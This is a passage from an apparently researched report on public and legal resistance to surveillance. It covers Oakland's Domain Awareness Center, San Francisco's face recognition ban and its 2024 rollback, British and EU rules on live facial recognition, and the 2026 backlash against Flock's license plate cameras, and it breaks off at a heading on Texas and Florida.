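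Two states passed versions of the model bill after removing most of its force. California's Senate approved a broad ban on supporting federal agencies that engaged in illegal data collection, but Media Alliance's *SB 828* describes the final version as much narrower. Under the California Legislature's *Assistance to federal agencies* (2014), the state must refuse a federal request to collect data only if it has "actual knowledge" that the collection is illegal. State officials will seldom know that before a court has ruled, and the requirement doesn't cover selling water, which is not a response to a request for data. The Michigan Legislature's *Fourth Amendment Rights Protection Act* (2018) bars state and local help with federal data collection, with five exceptions, including a warrant, the person's consent and any data that the state or locality collected legally. Legislators added the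 exception for legally collected data after critics pointed out that the state must share information about car accidents with the federal government.

### Oakland's Domain Awareness Center

Oakland's Domain Awareness Center began as a security project for the city's port, one of the largest on the US West Coast. It was to be a room, staffed around the clock, that showed live feeds from the port and the city on the same screens. The feeds would come from the port's own systems, the city's street cameras and ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire. The cameras and microphones were ordinary police equipment, but residents objected to combining them because staff in one room could then follow a person across the city. Oakland North's *Domain Awareness Center moves forward despite vocal opposition* (2013) reported that the project had $10.9 million in federal grants and that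 the city council voted 6 to 1 that November to go ahead, after dozens of residents had come to protest.

Opposition grew over the winter. At a five-hour meeting in February 2014, council members seemed unsure how a port project had turned into surveillance of the whole city, and they put off the vote until March 4. According to In These Times' *Oakland Activists Unite To Protect Privacy*, more than 35 organizations signed a letter to the council. Muslim and Asian American groups joined the campaign because of their experience as targets of surveillance. In *Domain Awareness Center, Phase 2 Contract Award* (2014), the Electronic Frontier Foundation asked the council to refuse the second-phase contract and warned that a "port-only" center would need careful thought, since the first phase already existed.

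The Oakland council split 4 to 4, and at about one in the morning Mayor Jean Quan broke the tie in favor of a smaller center. Protesters in the chamber, who wanted the project canceled, chanted "shame". KQED (2014) reported that the city would disconnect its street cameras and gunshot microphones from the system. The center could not expand beyond the port until the council had clear privacy and data policies, according to Oakland North's *DAC lives on, restricted to Port* (2014).

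Demand for surveillance policies in Oakland continued after the dispute over the city's surveillance center ended. A committee of residents drafted privacy rules for the center, and in 2016 the city set up a permanent Privacy Advisory Commission. In 2018 the council adopted a surveillance technology ordinance covering every city department. Santa Clara County, also in California, had passed the first such law in 2016.

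### How a surveillance ordinance works

Suppose a police department in a city with such an ordinance wants to buy a camera drone. The details differ between cities, but the usual sequence is this:

1. The department writes an impact report. It explains what the drone can record, where officers would fly it, what it would cost and how it could affect privacy, including in neighborhoods that police already watch closely. It also covers cheaper or less intrusive alternatives.
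2. The department drafts a use policy, which becomes binding if the council approves it. The policy lists permitted uses, who may view the footage, how long the department keeps it and which other agencies may receive it.
3. The city publishes both documents and holds a public hearing. In Oakland the privacy commission reviews them first and sends the council a recommendation.
4. The elected council votes. It can approve the drone, reject it or demand changes to the policy, and the department may not buy or fly the drone before that vote.
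5. Each year the department reports how often it used the drone, with whom it shared footage, what complaints it received and whether the drone achieved anything. The council can then tighten the policy or withdraw permission.

The ordinance forbids very little. A council that favors drones can approve every request for them, and the department that wants the equipment also writes the report on its dangers. The main effect is that residents learn about a tool before the city buys it, when the council can still refuse without losing money, and the annual report gives them facts they could not otherwise get. The ordinance does not bind federal agencies, which may still obtain the footage if the use policy allows sharing.

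### Why Oakland got rules and Utah did not

Oakland's council had authority over the people it wanted to restrain, because the city employed the police and owned the street cameras, and the council had to approve the contract. Utah's legislature could only restrict Bluffdale's sale of water to the NSA. Even if H.B. 161 had passed and survived in court, the NSA would still have decided what to collect, and it could have looked for water elsewhere.

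The two campaigns also differed in timing. Bluffdale had already borrowed the money and laid the pipes, and its contract guaranteed it about $350,000 a year, whereas the contract for Oakland's second phase still awaited approval. The Oakland council could also compromise, which allowed it to reach a decision despite a 4 to 4 split. The police and port kept a center, and opponents kept the city's cameras out of it. H.B. 161 offered its supporters in the legislature no such compromise, only a refusal to cooperate that might put $1.85 billion a year at risk. The versions that became law, in California and Michigan, were compromises about the conduct of state employees.

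Withholding a resource can work when a city owns the resource and the surveillance would be its own. The most concrete result of Oakland's campaign was that the city withheld the feeds from its street cameras. Control over their own surveillance has also allowed city councils, more recently, to cancel contracts with Flock, the license plate camera company. Oakland's success was more modest than what the Utah campaigners wanted, because its rules govern only one city's equipment, while Utah's bill was meant to hinder a national program that collected data on millions of people.

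### San Francisco's ban and Proposition E

In May 2019 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, passed a similar ordinance that also banned city departments from using face recognition, the first such ban in a major US city. The ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban* quotes the coalition behind the law, which said the city had given "the community a seat at the table". Aaron Peskin, the supervisor who sponsored the law, said license plate readers, body cameras and security cameras had valid uses, but argued that the public should know how departments used them.

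Opponents thought San Francisco's ban would keep a useful tool from police searching for suspects or missing people. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said the city was "more at risk of becoming Cuba than China", stuck with outdated technology. But the ban had little immediate effect, since the police had stopped testing face recognition in 2017, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Use of facial recognition technology banned in San Francisco*. Roughly two dozen US cities followed with bans or strict limits, including Oakland, Boston and Portland, Oregon.

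Five years later San Francisco's voters loosened the rules. Mayor London Breed put Proposition E on the ballot of March 5, 2024, and it passed with 54.09 percent, by 120,529 votes to 102,288, according to Ballotpedia's *San Francisco, California, Proposition E*. Mission Local (2024) reported that the measure would exempt new police drones and surveillance cameras from the 2019 ordinance, so they would need no board-approved policy and could include face recognition. The City Attorney read it the same way, as EFF noted in arguing against the measure. The police could also use other new surveillance tools for a year without the board's approval, according to KQED's *Proposition E*. The ballot title described the change as letting police use new technology "unless the Board of Supervisors disapproves". The 2019 ordinance had required a department to win the board's vote first.

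Breed argued that the old rules kept officers from using cameras and drones against shoplifting, car theft and break-ins. The ACLU of Northern California replied that the measure removed oversight, accountability and transparency. Axios' *Where San Francisco's most controversial ballot measures stand* (2024) linked the result to worry about crime and to the city's record overdose deaths in 2023. But crime was falling, according to figures from Breed's office cited by KQED (2024), with property crime down 30 percent since September, compared with the same period a year earlier, and violent crime down 4 percent. The measure's strongest support came from wealthy areas such as Seacliff and the Marina, though it also won some poorer districts, according to Mission Local's (2024) analysis of the returns.

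The vote is poor evidence of what San Franciscans thought about face recognition. Proposition E also relaxed the rules on car chases, cut the paperwork for officers who use force and capped patrol officers' administrative work at 20 percent of their time. A voter who wanted only the car chase changes had to accept the cameras too. Voters in a low-turnout primary also differ from residents in general. Even so, the result fits national surveys, in which resistance to surveillance weakens when a question mentions crime. The 2024 campaign was mostly about theft, unlike the 2019 debate, which was mostly about the harm face recognition could do to innocent people.

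The New Orleans council had already made a similar reversal, banning police use of face recognition in 2020 and allowing it again for violent crimes in 2022. In both cities the rule lasted only until crime became the bigger issue. Banning a tool the police do not have requires no one to give anything up, so the ban's passage reveals little about how voters will weigh it once the police say they need the tool. Procedural rules give the police less reason to seek repeal because a council can approve a popular use and keep limits on the rest. But they did not protect San Francisco's ordinance, which combined them with a ban.

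The reversal was also partial. The board's review still applies to other city departments, and the board can still reject a new police tool, although officers may have used it for months by then. Proposition E also passed narrowly and would have failed if 9,121 of its supporters had voted no.

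## Live facial recognition in Britain and the European Union

Live facial recognition software compares the faces on a live camera feed with a watchlist of people the police want to find. British police use it more every year, while the European Union forbids police to use it except in a few situations. In both places, opponents have fought mainly over the rules for its use, in courts and legislatures.

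### How a police deployment works

The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, has used the technology since 2016 and made it a routine tool in January 2020. Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, a High Court judgment, describe the procedure:

1. **Watchlist.** Officers select images of people they are looking for, and the software makes a biometric template, its list of numbers for a face, from each one. The list may include suspects, people wanted by the courts and offenders under court orders. Officers must delete it within 24 hours.
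2. **Camera.** Signs announce the deployment. The cameras, which are usually movable, film a small area, and the software makes a template of every face that passes through it.
3. **Match threshold.** A similarity score above a preset number triggers an alert.
4. **Officer's check.** A trained officer compares the two images and decides whether to approach the person. An alert alone is not supposed to justify an arrest or a search.
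5. **Deletion.** If there is no alert, the system deletes the template at once and blurs the face on the operator's screen. The Met deletes the video within 31 days.

Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but lets more wanted people pass undetected.

### How often the alerts are wrong

According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the cameras scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025 and produced 10 false alerts, or about one for every 300,000 faces. Officers did not stop four of the people wrongly flagged and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

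An officer who receives an alert needs to know what share of alerts are wrong, which is much higher than the risk of a false alert to a passerby. The local news site South West Londoner put that share at 0.56 percent in 2025, down from 87.5 percent in 2020. If 10 false alerts were 0.56 percent of the total, the system produced about 1,800 alerts. Neither rate counts the wanted people whom the cameras missed, because the police have no way of knowing about them in ordinary use.

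Eight of the 10 people falsely flagged were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The likelihood of this happening by chance depends on the share of passersby who were Black. If 30 percent were, eight or more of the 10 would be Black about once in 600 times, and if half were, about once in 18. Other possible causes are biased software and the makeup of the watchlist, since a person is more likely to be mistaken for someone on a list that contains many similar faces.

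A false alert can also lead to more than a short conversation. In February 2024 the system matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers doubted the match but still questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He says they held him for 30 minutes. The Met later paid him a settlement.

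### How far deployments have spread

At least 13 British police forces have used live facial recognition, according to *Police use of facial recognition*, a guide from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Researchers at the University of Reading describe a government plan to increase the number of camera vans from 10 to 50 and make them available to every force in England and Wales.

The Met is also moving from vans to cameras that stay in one area. Between October 2025 and March 2026 it ran a pilot in Croydon, south London, using cameras on lampposts and similar structures that officers monitored remotely. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the West End and Soho were to get such cameras by the end of 2026. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reports that a separate London trial by the rail police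 cost £320,000.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 962 | about 3,100 | Metropolitan Police |
| Met, fixed cameras in Croydon | over 470,000 | 173 | about 2,700 | SC Media |
| Rail police trial | over 500,000 | none directly | – | Liang |

The rail trial produced only one false match, so its cameras were about as accurate as the Met's. But at Croydon's arrest rate, scanning half a million faces would have led to about 180 arrests. An accurate system can still find nobody, so a force that publishes only its false alert rate has not shown that its deployments are worth the money.

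### What the British public thinks

The Metropolitan Police report that 85 percent of Londoners back the use of live facial recognition "to keep them safe". Earlier survey experiments showed that stating a benefit of this kind tends to raise support for surveillance.

In Britain, as in the United States, public comfort with facial recognition depends on its purpose. The data protection regulator, the ICO, found that 78 percent of respondents were comfortable with police using it to find missing people and 77 percent with using it to identify suspects after an incident. The second figure is weak evidence of support for live cameras, because searching stored images for a known suspect differs from scanning everyone on a street. Respondents who thought the technology was accurate or had a good opinion of the police were more comfortable. Discomfort was most strongly associated with concerns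 about civil liberties, privacy and officers relying too heavily on the software.

GB News' *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught* reports an Opinium poll of 2,000 British adults in which 57 percent saw live facial recognition as a step toward a surveillance state and 54 percent agreed that people who had committed no crime should not worry about police using it. Some respondents must therefore have held both views. Face Int, a biometric security company, paid for the poll, and each statement invited agreement, which may have inflated both numbers.

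People can support live facial recognition without approving of the current rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) drew on a consultation, a survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales, and meetings with underrepresented groups. It concluded that the public supports a specific law, though people disagree about what should be in it.

### What the courts have decided

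No act of Parliament deals specifically with police facial recognition. Forces rely on their general powers, data protection law and their own policies, and opponents have asked the courts whether this legal basis is enough. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, allows interference only if it is "in accordance with the law". This means the rules must be public, and clear enough that the outcome doesn't depend on an individual officer's whim.

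The first challenge, by Ed Bridges against South Wales Police, failed in the High Court in 2019 but partly succeeded in the Court of Appeal in 2020. Both courts accepted that scanning a face interferes with private life even if the system deletes the data almost immediately. The appeal judges found that the force's policies left officers too much discretion over where the cameras went and who went on a watchlist, which could include people about whom "intelligence is required". But they thought the effect on Bridges was negligible, and that scanning many other people did not make it more serious. This reasoning gives almost no legal weight to the number of innocent people scanned, which is campaigners' main objection.

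The Met rewrote its policy in September 2024 and now allows deployments only at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect major events and critical infrastructure, or on specific intelligence that a wanted person is likely to be at a place. To identify crime hotspots, the Met divides London into hexagons 400 meters across. A hexagon counts as a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which its crime is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police command.

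Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, argued that this still let the police choose almost any busy place. There is some basis for their argument, since a quarter of hexagons qualify on the crime rate alone, rising crime could bring the total to as much as half, and the policy also covers access routes within about 300 meters of a hotspot. The High Court nevertheless dismissed the claim in April 2026. Its *Press Summary* (2026) explains that the number of people passing a camera is not a criterion in the policy and that many busy places are not hotspots. The judges refused to admit a mathematician's analysis of how much of London the policy covered because they had to decide whether the rules prevented arbitrary choices, which even broad rules can do.

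The court did not decide whether the benefits of live facial recognition justify the intrusion, because the claimants did not raise that question. Holgate and Farbey also declined to consider permanent camera systems like Croydon's, saying that to do so would be speculation. The Met is now extending those systems. The claimants plan to appeal, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight*.

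### The police case and the civil liberties case

The police defend live facial recognition mainly by pointing to arrests. The Metropolitan Police had made more than 2,100 arrests with the technology by April 2026, according to its *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. More than a quarter of those in the year to September 2025 involved violence against women and girls. One man arrested in 2025 had been wanted by the courts for nearly ten years. Officers might not have found these people otherwise, though nobody has published an estimate of how many they would have caught by older methods.

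Evidence that the cameras reduce crime is weaker. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that crime in the Croydon pilot area fell by 10.5 percent from the previous year. Without a comparison to a similar area that had no cameras, the figure cannot show how much of the fall would have happened anyway.

Big Brother Watch objects that police treat millions of innocent people as suspects, and points out in *The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded "chilling" by campaigners* that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. The Met's numbers are compatible with that, as 962 arrests are about half of the estimated 1,800 alerts. Many of the other alerts were correct matches with people under court orders. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, police used the cameras to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested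 seven for breaking their conditions. Supporters will see this as a cheap way to supervise dangerous people. Critics will object that a tool for finding fugitives has become a routine check on people who have served their sentences.

Critics also fear that cameras will keep people away from demonstrations. The Met's policy instructs authorizing officers to weigh this risk, but the effect is hard to measure, since that would require counting the people who stayed at home because of the cameras.

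A committee letter published by the UK Parliament cites a warning from the campaign group Liberty that police software for searching stored images was, at certain settings, 100 times more likely to produce a false match for an Asian face than for a white one. This software is separate from live facial recognition. The Home Office says it has tested a replacement for the stored-image software and found it free of bias, and that the algorithm in its live camera vans has passed separate independent tests.

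### The law Britain plans

The government consulted on a legal framework from December 2025 to February 2026 and published its plans on November 4, 2026. It intends to pass a specific law, issue a binding code of practice and create an independent watchdog that could ask a court to stop a police force from using the technology. Police could use facial recognition only when they believe wanted people "could be present in an area", which is a low bar in a city of nine million. In 2019, Bridges's lawyers proposed a stricter test of reasonable suspicion or real probability that the people sought were there, but the courts held that the law did not require it.

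William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of both technologies, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he asked how the government would define necessity and proportionality, which safeguards would be in the act itself and whether the watchdog would have enough money. The answers depend on the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament when he wrote on November 17. Big Brother Watch wants the police to stop using live facial recognition until Parliament has legislated, but the government has paid for more vans while it drafts the law.

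### The European Union's ban and its exceptions

The EU starts from a prohibition. Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned police from using "real-time remote biometric identification", which includes live facial recognition, in publicly accessible places. The Act allows exceptions for three purposes:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
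- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, if the country's maximum sentence for it is at least four years.

Police can use these exceptions only if their member state has passed a law permitting it. A state may allow less than the Act does, or nothing. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police may start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours, and if the application fails they must stop and delete the data.

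Much of what the Met does would be illegal under these rules. Its watchlists can include people suspected of theft, which is not one of the 16 crimes, and the Carnival checks on registered sex offenders fit none of the three purposes. The Met also authorizes its own deployments without a judge's approval.

The European Parliament wanted a stricter ban than the final Act contains. The European Commission's 2021 proposal included a ban with exceptions for identifying suspects in 32 categories of crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years. In June 2023 Parliament voted to remove the exceptions and ban real-time identification in public places by anyone, including companies. National governments insisted on keeping the exceptions for the police. In the compromise of December 2023, Parliament accepted exceptions in return for the shorter list of crimes and the higher sentence threshold.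 It had also wanted to restrict searches of recorded footage to serious crimes and require a judge's approval. The final Act regulates such searches more loosely than live ones, which gives governments a reason to describe their systems as not live.

Hungary soon tested that boundary. In March 2025 its parliament made it an offense to attend banned events, in a measure aimed at the Budapest Pride march, and allowed police to identify participants with facial recognition. Attending a banned march is a minor offense, far below the Act's threshold for live identification. Whether Hungary's law broke the Act therefore depended largely on whether its matching counted as "real-time". The Act extends that term to short delays so that police cannot evade the ban by waiting a few minutes. A very large crowd marched that June despite the ban on the event, and the police later said they would not penalize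 participants. Hungary was either using facial recognition outside the permitted exceptions or exploiting the definition, so the episode shows little about how the exceptions work when a government follows them.

Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* warns Britain against copying the EU's AI Act, whose safeguards the group considers "at best vague". That criticism applies more to the Act's distinction between live and recorded searches than to its list of crimes, which is fairly precise.

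### Where data centers come in

The legal disputes in Britain and the EU were about police conduct, not data centers. Thompson and Carlo challenged the rules on why, where and against whom the Met could use its cameras. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) deals with similar matters, including which organizations a law should cover and who should approve a search. The AI Act's ban applies wherever the servers are. Some opponents of a particular data center may have mentioned facial recognition, but the main campaigns did not need to target one.

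Opponents of live facial recognition could challenge it without opposing physical installations. They knew which police forces used it, courts could examine those forces' published policies, and both the British government and the European Parliament were writing new law. A police camera van that leaves at the end of the day also gives residents little to oppose in a planning dispute. The fixed cameras in Croydon and central London are more like infrastructure. If fear of surveillance does lead people to oppose physical installations, resistance should appear there sooner than at a data center.

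## The backlash against Flock's license plate cameras

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company founded in 2017, sells fixed roadside cameras that record every passing car. In the summer of 2026, dozens of American cities dropped the company, candidates of both parties campaigned against it, and vandals sawed its cameras off their poles. ABC News' *Flock cameras trigger nationwide backlash over privacy concerns, police abuse* (2026) quotes Jay Stanley of the ACLU, who called it the biggest grassroots privacy backlash he had seen in more than 20 years. Opponents of a Flock camera know what it does and which police department pays for it, while opponents of a data center have to guess what its computers do.

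### From a passing car to a distant search

Flock's cameras, which are mounted on metal poles and usually solar-powered, photograph the back of each car. Software reads the plate and describes the vehicle. According to the ACLU's *Fight Creepy ALPR Cameras*, the description covers make, model, color, bumper stickers and scratches, so an officer can search for a red pickup with a dented door using only a witness's account. Flock says the cameras do not record continuously or identify the people inside the cars.

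Officers can put a plate on a "hot list" of stolen or wanted cars, and the system alerts them when a camera detects it. They can also search the database to find where a car has been. Seets (2026) explains in *What We Know*, a Pew Research Center analysis, that networked cameras can reconstruct a car's movements over days or weeks.

Flock's cameras in many towns are linked. In a letter to California police departments, Flock Safety (2026) said that its customers own their data and choose whether to share it. Many share it widely. EFF's *How Cops Are Using Flock Safety's ALPR Network to Surveil Protesters* reports that agencies commonly search thousands of networks across the country, even when they have no reason to think the car has left the region. An officer in Georgia can look up a car in Oregon without a warrant after typing a reason into a log.

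Flock says it has about 120,000 cameras in 49 states and scans 20 billion vehicles a month, or about 5,500 per camera per day. Outsiders can check only the camera count. SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* reports that by August 20, 2026, volunteers for the mapping site DeFlock had located 133,607 plate readers of all brands, about 110,000 of them Flock's. Since volunteers are bound to miss some, the company's figure is plausible.

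### Why opinion turned

Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) links the first cancellations to the escalation of President Trump's deportation campaign. Search logs that the ACLU obtained from Denver show more than 1,400 searches of the city's data for ICE since June 2024. A document from the City of Berkeley's police oversight board (2026) collects similar cases. In August 2025, an audit by the Illinois secretary of state found that Flock had broken state law by giving US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data through a national search feature. In Eugene, Oregon, police learned from a resident that Flock had switched a camera back on after the department ordered it shut down. Such cases made it hard for councils to trust Flock's assurance that customers control their own data.

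Searches aimed at protesters, Romani people and women seeking reproductive healthcare also caused alarm. EFF found them in records it obtained of more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. In August 2026 the Ohio public broadcaster WOSU reported that police had used cameras in Columbus in a 2025 search for a Texas woman who had had an abortion.

That month The Washington Post reported that at least 50 police officers faced charges or accusations of misusing plate readers, many for following wives and former girlfriends. One police chief in a small Georgia town had looked up his ex-girlfriend's plates roughly 600 times. Authorities in Kentucky alleged that an officer had tracked his ex-girlfriend more than 2,000 times. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, replied that the company had not created police abuse but was the first to build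 tools to find it. Police did misuse databases before Flock. The criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, both former police officers, note in City Journal that in 2016 the Associated Press counted more than 325 cases over three years in which police staff lost their jobs or were suspended for misusing confidential databases. But plate scans show a woman's recent movements, not just the address in her driver's license file.

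Misreads caused a different kind of harm. The ACLU describes officers holding a mother and her children at gunpoint because cameras had wrongly flagged their car as stolen. Such errors are hard to eliminate at Flock's scale. If one scan in a million falsely matched a stolen car, police would get 20,000 false alerts a month.

The left and the right object to Flock's cameras for different reasons. NPR's *Flock cameras draw opposition from across the political spectrum* (2026) reports that progressives cite the risks to immigrants and abortion patients, while conservatives warn that cameras near gun shops could help create a national gun registry. The cameras collect the same data in either case, so people who disagree about whom the state should watch can still agree to remove them.

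### Do the cameras solve crimes?

Flock's own estimates of how much crime its products help solve are hard to compare. In an older post, Flock Safety claimed that police solve 700,000 crimes a year with its products, or 10 percent of reported crime in the United States. Its sales brochure *Shape a safer future, together* (2025) raised the share to 15 percent. Flock Safety's *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026) gives 20 percent, but of a much smaller total, the cases that police cleared in places where Flock operates.

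The 20 percent figure comes from a survey of Flock's customers, in which 307 of the nearly 700 agencies that responded estimated what share of their solved cases had involved Flock. Many keep no formal count, so their answers are guesses by the people who chose to buy the cameras. Flock weighted the answers by each agency's crime figures and extrapolated to all its customers to get about one million investigations in 2025, which it calls a directional estimate. That total includes cases in which officers only searched the system, yet a Flock spokeswoman told the Associated Press that the technology had helped "solve approximately one million crimes".

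Police departments publish similar tallies. The City of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?* credits the system with helping to clear 134 cases in 2025, recover 87 stolen vehicles and find six missing people. These figures do not measure how many of those cases detectives would have solved without the cameras. Right Now Oregon (2025) reported a claim by police in Eugene that the cameras had sped up the recovery of stolen cars by 30 percent, to an average of 15.3 hours. The 2024 average was nearly 50 hours, so the time had fallen to about 30 percent of its earlier level, a much bigger improvement than the police claimed. Eugene still ended its Flock program within weeks.

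The best evidence on whether the cameras reduce crime is a working paper that Mourtgos and Adams summarize in City Journal. They compared monthly crime reports from 216 agencies that switched on their first camera at different times with reports from about 1,800 agencies of similar size. In the first year, vehicle theft fell about 11 percent relative to the comparison group, while other property crime did not fall by a similar amount. This suggests that the cameras caused the drop, since a general decline in crime should have reduced the other offenses too.

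The results on solving crimes are weaker. Vehicle theft clearances rose about 16 percent, but the rise began before the cameras went live, probably because departments bought them as part of a wider push against car theft. Even if the cameras caused the entire increase, a 16 percent rise would lift the national clearance rate only from 8.2 percent to about 9.5 percent. Owners were no more likely to get their cars back, though recovered cars were typically returned about six hours sooner. Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026) says the company supplied the installation data but did not fund or influence the research.

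But two earlier randomized experiments with license plate readers mounted on patrol cars, both more than a decade old, found no reduction in theft. In Atlanta, where the number of Flock cameras grew eightfold, the police did not clear a larger share of crimes, according to Jalopnik's *5,000 Flock Cameras Cover Atlanta, Yet The Police Are Resolving Fewer Crimes*. One city without a comparison group is weak evidence, but the result does not fit Flock's claim that more cameras per officer are associated with higher clearance rates.

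The cameras therefore probably prevent some car thefts. The company and the police most often mention murders and missing children. No study of similar quality supports their claims about these cases, though the cameras may well have been decisive in some of them.

### Three polls and the effect of a name

Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers* (2026) summarizes a YouGov survey of 20,000 people for The Washington Post, in which opponents outnumbered supporters, though most respondents had been in favor a year earlier. *What the Flock?* (2026), by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, surveyed 1,000 registered voters on September 10–14. The local news report *Most Americans oppose police use of license plate reader networks, Gallup finds* (2026) summarizes results that Gallup released in December. Gallup ran a split-sample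 experiment in which one group of adults read about camera networks in general and another read a version that named Flock.

| Poll | Opposed | In favor | Opposed, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, August | 46% | 38% | 55% |
| Navigator, September | about 53% | about 30% | about 64% |
| Gallup, December, no company named | 55% | 44% | 56% |
| Gallup, December, Flock named | 59% | 40% | 60% |

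The two Navigator shares in the table are calculated from its published figures, a 23-point margin against the cameras and 17 percent unsure. The last column excludes undecided respondents, who made up about a sixth of the first two samples and almost none of Gallup's. Without them, the results from YouGov and the first Gallup version are almost identical, so the increase from 46 to 55 percent is not evidence that opposition grew during the fall.

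The four-point gap between Gallup's two versions could easily be chance. The news report does not give the size of the groups, but Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), a comparable poll, split 1,001 adults into groups of 500 and 501. At that size, the margin of error on the gap is about 6 points, so naming Flock could have moved opinion anywhere from 2 points in its favor to 10 points against it. Gallup would have needed nearly 1,200 people in each group for a 4-point gap to exceed the margin of error. Weighting the responses widens the margin further.

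Among independents, 59 percent opposed an unnamed network and 68 percent opposed Flock, a gap of nine points. If independents were 45 percent of each group, the margin of error on that gap would also be about nine points, so even this difference is borderline. Gallup found little difference among Republicans or Democrats, and when a pollster compares several subgroups, one will often show a large gap by chance.

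The experiment still offers some evidence about why people oppose the cameras. If they mainly disliked them as a symbol of Big Tech, naming the company should have raised opposition considerably, but 55 percent opposed the network even when no company was named. Most of the opposition seems to be to police tracking cars, though Gallup's description of networks that "track" vehicles may itself have put some people off.

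In a Navigator poll, 62 percent of respondents were concerned about the use of Flock cameras, as were 55 percent of Republicans. Respondents then chose their top three worries from a list of eight. A third picked the collection of information on people not suspected of any crime, a third picked collection without consent, and 32 percent picked the government's ability to track where people go every day. About 24 percent chose stalking. All of these shares are below the 37.5 percent that each item would have received if everyone had picked three at random. Respondents evidently spread their choices widely, and some picked fewer than three. Three of the eight items also describe much the same fear, so people who shared it were split among them. These results show that surveillance matters to many people who dislike the cameras, but not that it outranks every other reason.

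Polls with other wordings have produced a wider range of results. CivicScience found 43 percent in support and 36 percent opposed in late August, around the time of the YouGov survey. Styf (2026), in *Poll*, reports that 63 percent of Wisconsin voters called the cameras an unacceptable violation of privacy. But the Marquette pollsters had first told them that 120,000 cameras let Flock and the police track vehicles, and the only other answer offered was that the cameras are an important police tool.

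Public support for license plate readers depends heavily on how police use them. *What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers*, a National Policing Institute survey of 1,435 adults, found that 54.4 percent opposed police use of the readers in their community. Yet 88.3 percent accepted using them to find missing or abducted children, while only 17.7 percent accepted using them to monitor protests. Most Americans likewise accept facial recognition only when police are investigating someone. One-sided messages for or against the cameras moved opinion by less than five points, but 57.5 percent of respondents said that safeguards they chose themselves would increase their support.

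### Canceled contracts

Cities usually rent the cameras by subscription, and EFF argues that contract renewals were the best chance to stop the cameras in 2025 because many councils had never voted on them. Vendors offered free trials, which let police skip formal purchasing, and the cameras were already part of daily police work by the time a bill arrived. Cities with a surveillance technology ordinance voted on the cameras at the start, but most cities have no such law.

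EFF counted at least 23 jurisdictions that ended, canceled or rejected Flock programs in 2025. Among them, Austin let a pilot expire, and Evanston, Illinois, terminated a network of 19 cameras. The count also includes Denver because its council unanimously rejected the contract, but by EFF's own account the mayor then extended it, and the cameras stayed.

Jurisdictions then began pausing or canceling contracts much faster. DeFlock counted about 100 that had done so in 2026 by late summer. Politico's early August count, cited by ABC News, was just over 50. The ACLU lists eight decisions against Flock in Minnesota in August, including votes or announcements in St. Paul, Duluth and Burnsville. Councils made some decisions, and police chiefs or mayors made others before a council could act. In Pflugerville, Texas, the council suspended the cameras after a records request showed that more than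 400 agencies had used the city's system, although the city had authorized only 83.

The cost of the cameras helped opponents in some places. El Cerrito, California, which voted 3 to 2 against renewal, will save $315,000 over three years. EFF reports that officials in Hays County and San Marcos, Texas, asked for evidence that the cameras worked and got none.

Flock says that far more jurisdictions are partnering with it than canceling. A hundred departures are fewer than 2 percent of the 6,000 communities it claims to serve. But in December Flock cut 391 jobs, or 28 percent of its staff, after growing more slowly than it had expected, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026). *Flock lays off over quarter of staff after nationwide backlash* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes its founders, who called the year the "most challenging" they had faced but blamed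 industry-wide conditions as well as their own problems. Investors had valued the company at $8.4 billion in April.

A city that cancels its Flock contract loses its own cameras and their record of cars on its streets, but cameras run by the next town, the county sheriff, a shopping center or a homeowners' association stay in place. The city can also buy plate readers from another company, such as Motorola or Axon. Cleveland extended its Flock contract for six months and plans to seek bids for a new vendor in 2027. Tallahassee suspended its contracts with both Flock and Motorola. Switching vendors may satisfy a council that objects to Flock's handling of data, but a council that objects to tracking cars has to stop using plate readers from any vendor.

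### Orders in Texas and Florida

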